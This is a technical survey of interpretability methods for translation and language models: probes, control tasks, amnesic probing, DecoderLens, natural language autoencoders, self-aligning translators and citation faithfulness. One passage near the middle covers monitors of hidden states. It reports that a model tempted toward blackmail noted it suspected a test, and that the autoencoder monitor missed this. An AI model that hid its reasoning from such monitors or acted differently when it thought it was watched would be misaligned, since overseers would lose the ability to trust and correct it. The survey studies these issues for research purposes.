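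Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 50 percent. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the methods rank the top words badly or because the models need more context to do the task at all. If the models need the context, tests that keep only a small part of the text can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, because the output is poor whichever words remain. Even with the amount of text controlled, the inputs are still unnatural because the test replaces word vectors with zeros.

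## Probing the hidden states of a translation model

Probing examines the vectors a model computes between input and output, without changing the input to see how the output changes, as removal methods do. A probe measures what information these hidden states contain across thousands of sentences, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, whereas an attribution score concerns one word of one translation.

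### Training a classifier on a frozen translator

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied how much translation models learn about the structure of words. They trained a two-layer recurrent encoder-decoder with attention on transcripts of TED talks. Each hidden state was a vector of 500 numbers. They then froze the model's weights, ran annotated sentences through the encoder and saved the hidden state at every word. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its vector.

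For Arabic, the classifier received 500 numbers and chose among 42 tags. It learned from about half a million hand-tagged words, and its score was its accuracy on 62,000 others. The translator must stay frozen while the classifier trains. Otherwise, the encoder might learn parts of speech from the labels, and the score would no longer measure what the encoder had learned from translating.

A probing classifier's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 30 percent of the words are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" scores 30 percent. Assigning each word its most frequent tag scores much higher, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A researcher can isolate what the encoder adds by also training the probing classifier on the word vectors before they enter the encoder, or on the states of an encoder with random weights, and comparing the scores.

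### Word structure in the encoder and decoder

Belinkov and colleagues compared two ways of feeding words to the translator. A word-based system learns one vector for each word, while a character-based system builds the vector from the word's letters. In each cell below, the word-based result comes first. Accuracies are percentages:

| Translation | Accuracy, human tags | Accuracy, automatic tags | BLEU |
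|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 80.3 / 93.7 | 89.6 / 95.4 | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Arabic–Hebrew | 78.2 / 92.5 | 88.3 / 94.7 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| German–English | 87.7 / 94.6 | 93.5 / 94.6 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
| French–English | none | 94.6 / 95.6 | 37.8 / 38.8 |
| Czech–English | none | 75.7 / 79.1 | 23.2 / 25.4 |

The Czech scores are low partly because the task is harder, with 368 tags against 33 for French. Scores for human and automatic tags also differ for reasons unrelated to the translator, and the human tags are the better evidence. Other programs produced the automatic tags, so a classifier could score well by learning those programs' tagging patterns. For Arabic, the classifier also had about five times as much training data with automatic tags as with human tags.

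Character-based input helped most with words missing from the training data. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, it raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on those words. Arabic attaches "the" to a noun as the prefix "Al-", which a character-based model can recognise even in a noun that was not in its training data. On full morphological tagging, with 1,969 possible tags, the classifier for the character-based Arabic–English encoder reached 81.7 percent, compared with about 84 percent for a dedicated Arabic tagger.

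States from the first encoder layer gave higher accuracy than the original word vectors, presumably because they include context. They also gave higher accuracy than states from the second layer, although adding that layer improved Arabic–Hebrew translation by 1.11 BLEU for the word-based system and 0.56 for the character-based one. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers concentrate on word structure and higher ones on meaning. Their data fit the claim about word structure, but they ran no probes for meaning.

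The target language also affected how much the encoder states captured about Arabic word structure. Among systems trained to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, German and Hebrew, the English system's states were the most informative and the Hebrew system's the least, even though Hebrew has rich morphology similar to that of Arabic. This may be because the English system translated better. To test this explanation, another system was trained to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its states were less useful for tagging than those of the translation systems, so a high BLEU score does not guarantee informative states.

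The decoder's states were nearly as informative as the encoder's, with an accuracy of 86.7 percent on Arabic words compared with 89.6 percent for the encoder. Removing attention lowered the decoder's accuracy only to 85.5 percent but the encoder's to 74.1 percent. This is likely because a decoder without attention cannot access the state at each source word, so storing a word's details there is less useful for translation.

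### Syntax in the encoder

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) had already applied the procedure to English syntax. They fed encoder states from several sequence-to-sequence systems to classifiers that predicted syntactic properties of the source, such as whether a sentence was active or passive. *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2019) examines, without a classifier, which words have hidden states close to a given word's state, and measures how much of the original word vector the hidden states retain.

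Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained translation models from English into six languages and used their hidden states to predict which phrases each English word belonged to. The encoders learned similar syntax whatever the target language was. This doesn't contradict the Arabic results, which concern word forms in a language with far more of them. On several of the prediction tasks, the hidden states did better than recurrent networks trained directly on those tasks. A conventional grammar-based parser had lower overall accuracy but often did well on the sentences that the neural models got wrong, so the encoders had not simply learned the parser's grammar.

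### Information that a model may not use

The central objection to probing is that a model need not use everything a classifier can find in its states. A result from Belinkov and colleagues' English–Arabic system illustrates this. When they built the decoder's word vectors from letters, the probe's accuracy on decoder states rose from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, but BLEU fell slightly, from 13.37 to 13.00. They suggest the decoder gained little because it still had to choose its output from a list of whole words.

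A translation model can also encode a property as a by-product of something else. To translate "walk", the encoder has to preserve which word it is, and that is enough to guess that it is probably a verb. A powerful classifier could therefore memorise the tag for each word and score well on states that contain nothing about grammar except the word's identity. Researchers have developed control tasks to detect this kind of memorisation. Amnesic probing tests whether the rest of the model uses the property.

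### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the classifier a second task that it can learn only by memorising. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher first assigns a random tag to every distinct word, then relabels the whole dataset accordingly. "Walk" might become an adjective, and it would be one in every sentence. The classifier trains on these labels in the same way as on the real ones, and the researcher compares the two results:

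selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear classifier predicts 92 percent of the real tags and 66 percent of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity is 26 points. A classifier with a hidden layer gets 93 and 88 percent, so its selectivity is 5 points. The second classifier is slightly more accurate, but it memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the translation model.

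These numbers are invented, but Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear classifiers were about as accurate as those with hidden layers and more selective. A hidden layer improved accuracy on a harder task, predicting which words depend on which. Redesigning such classifiers could make them more selective but slightly less accurate. The usual way to restrain these networks is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it often failed to make them more selective.

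Belinkov and colleagues used a classifier of this kind, with dropout and a hidden layer of about 500 units. For 42 tags it has roughly 270,000 weights, compared with 21,000 for a linear classifier. Their study predates control tasks, so we can't tell from it how much the classifier memorised. They also tried a linear classifier, which produced lower scores but similar trends. Their comparisons between layers and between languages are therefore more convincing than any single accuracy in the table.

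Selectivity has its own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt to obtain the tags from a language model. The method scored 74.48 percent on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags:

94.28 − 74.48 = 19.80

By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but it was the most selective in a different test in the same work, based on models with random weights. Because of this contradiction, the researchers questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The assumption is doubtful because the random labels depend on the word, so states that preserve the word's identity make those labels easier to learn. A probe's low selectivity may therefore be due to the states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than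 as evidence that the probed property is missing.

A control also has to match the shortcut a probe could take, which isn't always memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it answer correctly when transplanted into a run without that reasoning. States from early positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, so position alone can't account for their advantage. Measured by AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as chance, the average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, both decoder-only models.

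### Amnesic probing

Even a highly selective probe only establishes that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, then subtracted from each hidden state h the part that lies along the classifier's weights w:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

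If h is (2, 3) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 5 and w · w is 2. The new state is (2 − 2.5, 3 − 2.5), or (−0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with w is zero. The classifier now gives every state the same score. A new classifier may still predict the property from another direction, so the researcher repeats the procedure until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered states.

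Any such deletion does some damage, so it must be compared with removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If removing part of speech hurts the predictions much more than that, the model was probably using part of speech or something closely related to it. Elazar and colleagues ran this test on BERT, an encoder-only model, as it predicted missing words, and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much the predictions depended on that property. This is direct evidence against treating probe scores as measures of importance.

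The same test would suit the Dutch sentence in which "his" replaced "her". A probe on the decoder's states might well detect that "leraar" is masculine. To find out whether the model needs this information to choose "zijn", an analyst could remove the gender directions and see whether the probability of "zijn" falls relative to "haar".

The result would still need careful interpretation. Grammatical gender probably correlates with occupations and stereotypes in the training data, so the deleted directions may have encoded those too. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and a network may be able to recover the property from what remains. As with value zeroing, the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

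### Labels, access and single outputs

Training a probe takes little compute, but labelling its data may take a lot of work. Belinkov and colleagues used about half a million hand-tagged words for Arabic and 900,000 for German. For French and Czech they relied on automatic taggers, which work only for properties that an existing program can label. The analyst needs new labels for each new property, a separate classifier for each layer, and access to the model's hidden states.

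Probing provides general information about the model. Knowing that the first encoder layer represents Arabic plurals well doesn't explain why a particular plural was translated as a singular. One can apply a trained probe to that sentence, and if it predicts a singular, the encoder may have lost the information. But the probe also makes mistakes, so for a single word it is hard to tell whether the translation model or the probe went wrong.

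### DecoderLens

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the labels and the extra classifier by using the model's own decoder to interpret the hidden states. Cross-attention normally receives the vectors from the last encoder layer. DecoderLens instead gives it the vectors from an earlier layer, for example the third of six, and the decoder generates text as usual. Repeating this for every layer shows what text the decoder can produce from the input at each stage of encoding. An encoder with six layers needs six runs per sentence, one of which is the ordinary translation.

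Langedijk and colleagues applied the method to models for question answering, logical reasoning, speech recognition and translation. Low and intermediate encoder layers solved the simpler subtasks with high precision. This fits the earlier finding that a translation model's first layer represents word structure best, though the two studies examined different architectures and tasks.

Unlike a probe, DecoderLens extracts information with a component that the model itself uses. It also works on one sentence at a time. However, the decoder was trained only on the final layer's vectors. If it produces nonsense from the second layer's vectors, the information may be missing or may be in a form the decoder can't use. A correct word from an early layer is therefore more informative than an incorrect one. Even then, the decoder normally receives that information only after the remaining layers have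 changed it.

The Jacobian lens is a related technique for reading the intermediate layers of decoder-only models, which have no encoder to cut short. It uses derivatives to measure how small changes in an intermediate state affect later stages of the model, and averages these derivatives over many positions to obtain a linear map from hidden states to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar states, computing a separate average for each group and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

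### Translating hidden states into text

A list of words describes a hidden state only partly, and a probe can find only the property it was trained to detect. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 instead train a language model to describe hidden states in sentences. These methods come from research on large language models, mostly decoder-only ones, rather than from machine translation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction,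 so it needs no labels for what the states mean.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries of ordinary text. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

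In one case, the descriptions helped explain a specific output. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one conversation before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. A probe for Russian could have confirmed the suspicion, but only if someone had already thought to look for Russian.

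They also tested whether the content of a description affected the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words to a mouse and its related words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's state. With a large enough scale, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Like amnesic probing, this method gives evidence that the model used the information, but it changes the content instead of deleting it.

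The verbaliser's main weakness is that it invents details. Given a text on Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. False claims were frequent, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but not claims about what the model was "thinking". Like an overly powerful probe, but on a much larger scale, the verbaliser might also infer things from a state that the original model never inferred, because it is itself a capable language model.

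Activation oracles, which answer questions about a hidden state, have a similar problem. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. An oracle asked about Russian can also make a plausible guess from the question itself, a cue that is absent when a description mentions Russian unprompted.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a system that writes example texts that should produce a hidden state pointing in nearly the same direction as the one under study. This makes the result easier to check, because an analyst can run each example through the model and measure the similarity. On Qwen3.6-27B, the examples matched unseen hidden states better than natural language autoencoders or a search through existing text did. Measuring the similarity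 can confirm that an example produces a similar state, but a person still has to work out which feature of the example is responsible.

This method takes far more computation than a linear probe. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors, after the initial stage with summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one state for every word of a twenty-word translation would take about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one small calculation per state.

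Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into reading hidden states because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes reading what it does write a less dependable safeguard. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in words, are one candidate, but an experiment on Opus 4.6 showed how they can fail. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own text did, apparently because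 the researchers had sampled only fifty words from responses thousands of words long. Even descriptions of states right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

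## A translator that outputs its own word alignment

Designers can train a translation model to include an explanation in its output, instead of interpreting it from the outside with probes or verbalisers. *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne, 2018) presents a model that writes a list of operations instead of a sentence. Carrying out the operations builds the translation, and the list also records the word alignment, meaning which source word each translated word belongs to. The network is a standard encoder-decoder transformer, and only the text it learns to produce is different.

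### Five operations

The operations control two pointers. A read head points at one source token, and a write head points at one place in the unfinished translation. The translation can also contain markers that reserve room for words the model will write later.

- POP_SRC moves the read head one token to the right.
- INSERT(t) writes the target token t at the write head.
- SET_MARKER puts a new marker at the write head.
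- JMP_BWD moves the write head to the nearest marker on its left.
- JMP_FWD moves the write head to the nearest marker on its right.

The translation starts as a single marker, X₁, with the write head on it. New words and markers go immediately to the left of the marker under the write head.

Stahlberg and colleagues illustrate this with a Japanese sentence that becomes "stable operation of 2000 hr was confirmed". The table groups the operations by the source token under the read head, and a word in quotation marks stands for its INSERT operation:

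| Source token | Operations | Translation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | SET_MARKER, "2000", POP_SRC | X₂ 2000 X₁ |
| hr | "hr", POP_SRC | X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
| の (of) | JMP_BWD, SET_MARKER, "of", POP_SRC | X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
| 安定 (stable) | JMP_BWD, "stable", POP_SRC | stable X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
| 動作 (operation) | "operation", POP_SRC | stable operation X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr X₁ |
| を (object marker) | JMP_FWD, JMP_FWD, "was", POP_SRC | stable operation X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr was X₁ |
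| 確認 (confirmation) | POP_SRC | unchanged |
| し (do) | "confirmed", POP_SRC | stable operation X₃ of X₂ 2000 hr was confirmed X₁ |
| た (past tense) | none | unchanged |

The duration comes first in the Japanese sentence but belongs in the middle of the English one. The model therefore sets a marker before writing "2000", jumps back to it to write "of", and jumps back again to write "stable operation". It then jumps forward twice to return to the end of the sentence. Removing the markers leaves the finished translation.

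The published example uses 21 operations to produce the seven English words: seven insertions, eight POP_SRC, two SET_MARKER and four jumps. The model's rules require nine POP_SRC operations for the nine source tokens, so the example ends one operation short.

### Reading off the alignment

Each translated word aligns with the source token that was under the read head when the model wrote it. In the table, "stable" aligns with 安定 and "operation" with 動作.

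A source token may produce several target words, but each target word gets exactly one source token, so this format can't align the last two words correctly. "Confirmed" translates 確認 し た as a unit, but the alignment links it only to し. Nothing in the Japanese corresponds to "was", but the format can't leave a word unaligned, so "was" is aligned with the object marker を.

The markers also define a tree, in which each marker groups the words and markers inserted at it. Stahlberg and colleagues show that every valid operation sequence corresponds to a derivation in a formal grammar. This tree doesn't represent English syntax. In the example, it groups "stable operation of" together, whereas a linguist would group "of 2000 hr".

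Without the markers and jumps, the model's output is a list of target words in source order. For one Portuguese sentence, this list was "behavior of clones pennisetum subjected to periods restriction water controlled". The markers and jumps are instructions for rearranging this gloss into fluent English.

### Making training sequences with Giza++

Ordinary collections of translations contain no operations, so Stahlberg and colleagues had to create them. They first aligned their training data with Giza++, the statistical aligner also used as a comparison in the attention studies. Li (2022) explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* that Giza++ learns from translated sentence pairs without hand-made alignments. It alternates between estimating which words translate which and using those estimates to improve the alignments.

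Suppose the data contain only "das Haus" with "the house" and "das Buch" with "the book". At first, every link within a pair is equally likely. "Das" occurs twice with "the" and once each with "house" and "book", so the first estimate of the probability that "das" translates to "house" is 0.25. "Haus" occurs once each with "the" and "house", so its probability of translating to "house" is 0.5. In the next round, the link between "house" and "Haus" is therefore twice as strong as the link between "house" and "das". The full Giza++ model also accounts for word order and how many words each word tends to produce.

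A short program then converts each aligned sentence pair into operations. It goes through the source from left to right and looks up the target words linked to each token. For each target word, it adds the jumps to the correct gap in the translation, a SET_MARKER if earlier words are still missing from that gap, and the word itself. After processing all the words linked to a source token, it adds POP_SRC. Links that would give a target word a second source token must be removed before the conversion.

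The transformer then learns to predict these sequences in the usual way, including any mistakes Giza++ made. The sequences aren't unique, because an extra SET_MARKER at the end changes neither the translation nor the alignment. The model may therefore spread its probability for a translation over several sequences.

### Translation quality

Stahlberg and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to write either plain English or operations. The BLEU scores on the test sets were:

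| Source language | Training pairs | Plain text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 587,000 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| Portuguese | 513,000 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| Japanese | 1 million | 28.1 | 28.8 |

Operations scored higher than plain text for two languages and lower for one, with all differences under one point. On the Japanese development set, the order was reversed, with 28.3 for plain text and 28.1 for operations. The new format therefore seems to have had little effect on translation quality.

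An unconstrained model can also write invalid sequences, for example by jumping to a marker that doesn't exist. On the Japanese test set, 92.49 percent of its outputs were valid. Nearly all the others had too few POP_SRC operations, so the read head never reached the end of the source. A decoder that rules out illegal operations at each step prevents these errors without retraining the model.

### The cost of writing operations

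The number of operations equals the number of source and target tokens combined, plus markers and jumps. The output is therefore about twice as long as plain text even when the translation needs no reordering, and three times as long in the Japanese example. The model has to generate these operations one after another.

Operations also needed a wider beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and extends the most promising ones. Stahlberg and colleagues kept eight candidates for operations and four for plain text, based on results for the Japanese development set. The example sentence is three times as long when written as operations, so with twice the candidates it requires roughly six times as many predictions.

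Training took 350,000 steps instead of 250,000. It also required running an aligner over the whole training set, but no manual labeling.

### Alignment error rate (AER) and its reference

Stahlberg and colleagues compared their model's alignments with alignments read from attention, using the Japanese–English test set:

| Source of the alignment | AER (percent) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 63.7 |
| Supervised attention | 54.7 |
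| Operation sequence | 21.5 |

The supervised model was also trained to make its attention weights match given word alignments. The operation sequence has a much lower error rate than either, but the comparison favours it in two ways.

These translations had no human alignments, so Stahlberg and colleagues created a reference by running Giza++ on the operation model's own translations and keeping one source token per target word. The score of 21.5 percent therefore measures how closely the model's alignments match those of the aligner that supplied its training data. A model that had learned to reproduce Giza++'s alignments, including the errors, would score well. Giza++ had made many errors on the hand-aligned sentences in the attention studies.

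The attention baselines were also different networks. A transformer has many cross-attention maps, so the researchers used recurrent models, which usually have one. These models scored more than 4.5 BLEU points lower at translation, so the researchers had them process translations that the plain-text transformer had already written. The comparison therefore changes the network, the translations and the alignment method at once. The differences in network and translations are unlikely to account for the whole gap, but its exact size means little.

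### A mistranslation traced to one word

In one Portuguese example, the model wrote "abroad" where the human reference has "the body shape". At that point the read head was on "exterior", which can mean "abroad" in Portuguese. A reader can immediately see from this link that the model chose the wrong sense of a source word and did not invent something.

A developer could now check how the training data translate "exterior", or add a rule for the term. But the alignment doesn't explain why the model produced "abroad". The rest of the phrase is about performance and temperament, which should have favoured the other sense. The operations can't show whether the model failed to use that context or used it wrongly. A contrastive attribution between the two translations would address that question more directly.

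### Stating an alignment and following it

The translation and its alignment come from the same list of operations, so they are always consistent. Readers can find the link between "abroad" and "exterior" directly in the model's output, without choosing a layer or averaging several attention heads.

This guarantee covers the output but not the computation behind it. When the network predicts a word, it can still use every source token and the entire prefix. Stahlberg and colleagues did not steer the attention layers towards the alignment during training or inference.

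Suppose someone shifts the alignment links in the training data so that each translated word is linked to the word just right of its real source. The encoder processes the whole source sentence before the decoder writes anything, so a capable network could probably learn sequences with the shifted links too. It might translate just as well, but its stated alignments would be consistently wrong.

The operations probably influence the words somewhat, since they are part of the prefix. The earlier POP_SRC operations fix the read position before the model writes a word. Analysts could insert an extra POP_SRC and check whether the next word changes to match the next source token. They could also delete the source token aligned to a word and check whether this lowers the word's probability more than deleting any other token. Stahlberg and colleagues report neither test.

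They did examine their transformer's 48 cross-attention heads and found that many had an interpretable relation to the operations. One head in the fourth layer closely follows the read position, shifting its attention to the next source token at every POP_SRC. This is partial evidence that the network uses the source token given in its alignment. However, the model must track the read position anyway to know how many POP_SRC operations remain, and this head might do only that. Another head, in the second layer, attends to the three tokens to the right of the read position. If the network uses information from that head to produce words, its output also depends on source tokens that the alignment leaves out.

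### Feeding the named source into the prediction

Designers can tie the computation more closely to the stated alignment by building the alignment into the network. *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a transformer with an extra attention head that gives a weight of 1 to the aligned source token and 0 to all the others. The network combines this head's output with the ordinary heads' outputs before it predicts the word, so the aligned token's vector is always an input to the prediction. The model may still rely mainly on the other heads, and the vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

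Stahlberg later worked on a related format for tasks such as grammar correction, where most of the output repeats the input. In *Seq2Edits* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2020), the model writes a series of edits instead of a full sentence. Each edit has a tag, the end position of a span in the source, and a replacement. When the model corrects "After many years he still dream to become a super hero", its first edit keeps the first three words, and its second inserts a comma with the tag PUNCT for punctuation. Other tags include SVA, for subject–verb agreement.

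The network predicts the tag, then the position, then the replacement. The layers that choose the replacement receive the tag and the encoder vector at that position, so the stated reason and location are direct inputs to the correction. For spans that an edit leaves unchanged, the link to the source is exact because a program copies them.

This format took less computation than plain text, whereas translation operations took more. In the grammar data, an average sentence had 13.0 target tokens but only 4.7 edits, and correction ran up to 5.2 times faster. Stahlberg and Kumar found no invalid outputs even without constraints. Adding error tags raised the main accuracy score for grammar correction from 45.9 to 48.6 in one comparison of large models, but the tags made almost no difference for merging two sentences. The tags are still predictions, and the model could label a correction as punctuation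 while making it for some other reason.

Copying gives a stronger guarantee when the output contains facts from a table. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the name of a data field wherever a value should appear. In a basketball report, for example, the model writes a reference to the visiting team's city, and a program replaces it with "Portland". Because the program inserts the value, the displayed value comes from the field the model named.

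The model still has to choose the right field. If two players both scored 30 points, it can name the wrong player's field and produce a correct sentence with an incorrect reference. This was rare in 20 basketball reports, where annotators judged more than 99 percent of the references correct, compared with 35 to 46 percent for a method that searched the finished text for matching values. In a user study, the references cut the average time for checking a text by 20 percent. With references, BLEU usually fell by one to three points on basketball reports, although GPT-4's scores on short biographies rose. Up to 4 percent of outputs in these tests contained a reference that the program couldn't resolve. The words between the references aren't guaranteed to match the data.

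### Time markers in speech recognition

Speech systems have used almost the same method as the operation sequence model. In *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation*, Hu, Puvvada and colleagues (2025) trained Canary, an encoder-decoder speech model, to write a start time and an end time around every word. A separate aligner supplied the times for the training data. The model's precision and recall averaged about 90 percent, where a word counted as correct if it matched the reference and both its times were within 240 milliseconds of the reference times.

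Hu and colleagues compared Canary's written word times with those from WhisperTimestamped, which derives them from cross-attention. At a tolerance of 240 milliseconds, precision was 95.8 percent for Canary and 83.6 percent for WhisperTimestamped. At 480 milliseconds, it was 96.4 and 96.1 percent. Much of Canary's advantage therefore comes from small timing differences. As with Giza++, the reference times came from the aligner that had supplied the training labels, so some of those differences may reflect the aligner's conventions.

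The effect on output quality depended on the task. In transcription, the word error rate rose only from 8.8 to 9.0 percent, and it didn't rise at all when the same model was asked for a transcript without times. In speech translation, the average BLEU score fell from 26.1 to 21.7. Translation also requires the times to run out of order, much like the jumps in an operation sequence. In one German translation, the verb "hinterherbleiben" came last but had an earlier time than the words before it, because the English speaker had said "lag behind" earlier.

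A loss of 4.4 BLEU points is far larger than any loss in the operation-sequence experiments. The two formats and tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but the result shows that not every self-explaining format has as small an effect on quality as the 2018 one did.

### Interleaving source and translation

Simultaneous translation, which starts before the speaker has finished, also needs explicit links between source and output. *Token-Level Serialized Output Training for Joint Streaming ASR and ST* (2023) describes a speech model whose single decoder produces the transcript and the translation together. An external word aligner determines how transcript and translation words alternate in the training data.

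In *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder-only language model on a similar mixture, in which each chunk of source text is followed by a signal to stop reading, the chunk's translation, and a signal to stop writing. For one headline, the model reads "Avalanche at Washington state ski resort" and translates it into Chinese before reading "kills 1, traps 5". The two signals work much like POP_SRC, but for whole phrases, and there are no jumps.

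Fu and colleagues designed this format for speed, not explanation. Unlike the operation sequence, though, it rules out some possible sources of a word. The second chunk hasn't arrived when the model translates the first, so it can't have influenced that translation. The model may still use any of the earlier text, so the format doesn't identify a single source.

### Alignment as a separate task

Most translation systems didn't adopt explicit alignment. Li writes that word alignment became a niche subject once neural networks could translate without it. People who still need alignments often get them from separate tools. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026), for example, describes a model that only adds timestamps to an existing transcript. It too learned from another aligner's labels, because hand annotation would have cost too much.

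In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) asked a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to write alignments, and it did much better on single sentences than on whole documents. They gave it a text, its translation and one worked example. For single sentences, the alignment error rate (AER) ranged from 17.9 percent for Latin–Greek to 62.8 percent for English–Japanese. For whole documents, it was between 93.5 and 99.6 percent, so almost none of the links were right. Their own method, which compares word vectors and gradually narrows the search to matching regions of the two texts, averaged 32.6 percent on documents.

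This experiment used a small model that was not trained for the task, and Wastl and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning made language models competitive at aligning sentences. The experiment also tested alignments of existing translations, whereas the operation sequence model aligns each word while writing the translation.

### Citations as links to a source

Writing a source next to each part of the output is now most familiar from question answering, where a retrieval system finds several passages and a language model writes an answer that cites them by number. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat these citations as self-explanations. They distinguish a correct citation, where the passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the passage also causally affected it. For example, a model that learned the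 capital of Germany in training can answer without using the passages, then cite any passage that mentions Berlin.

They tested this by taking a few words from an answer by Command R+, a language model built to give answers with citations, and adding them to a different passage. The model cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when it was chosen at random.

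Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller decoder-only model, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. The citation moved to the altered text for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of the statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. In the control, the rate was zero.

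The control also showed that a loose count cannot measure the effect of the planted words when the altered passage is one that the model had already cited for another sentence. The loose count gave a rate as high as 90 percent in that case, but the model cited the passage somewhere in every answer even without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct final answers. None of them moved its citations clearly less often than the original, so learning to answer correctly didn't make the citations more faithful. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

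The planted-word test assumes that the model still takes its answer from the original passage, but the model may have used the planted words, since they contain part of that answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. Still, a citation that moves to an irrelevant passage because of four added words is poor evidence of where the answer originally came from.

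### Making citations more precise and testable

Some recent systems try to make the stated evidence more specific. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for having language models cite both a document and the exact supporting passage for each claim. One method restricts the model to a grammar of valid citations, much as the constrained decoder rules out illegal operations. The models were generally good at finding the right document but had trouble finding the exact passage.

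*CAGE* (2026) describes a system that first writes a map linking each point of the planned answer to supporting documents. It then generates the answer from the question and the map, without access to the documents, so they can affect the answer only through the map. The model may still add facts from memory, and the map could misrepresent the documents.

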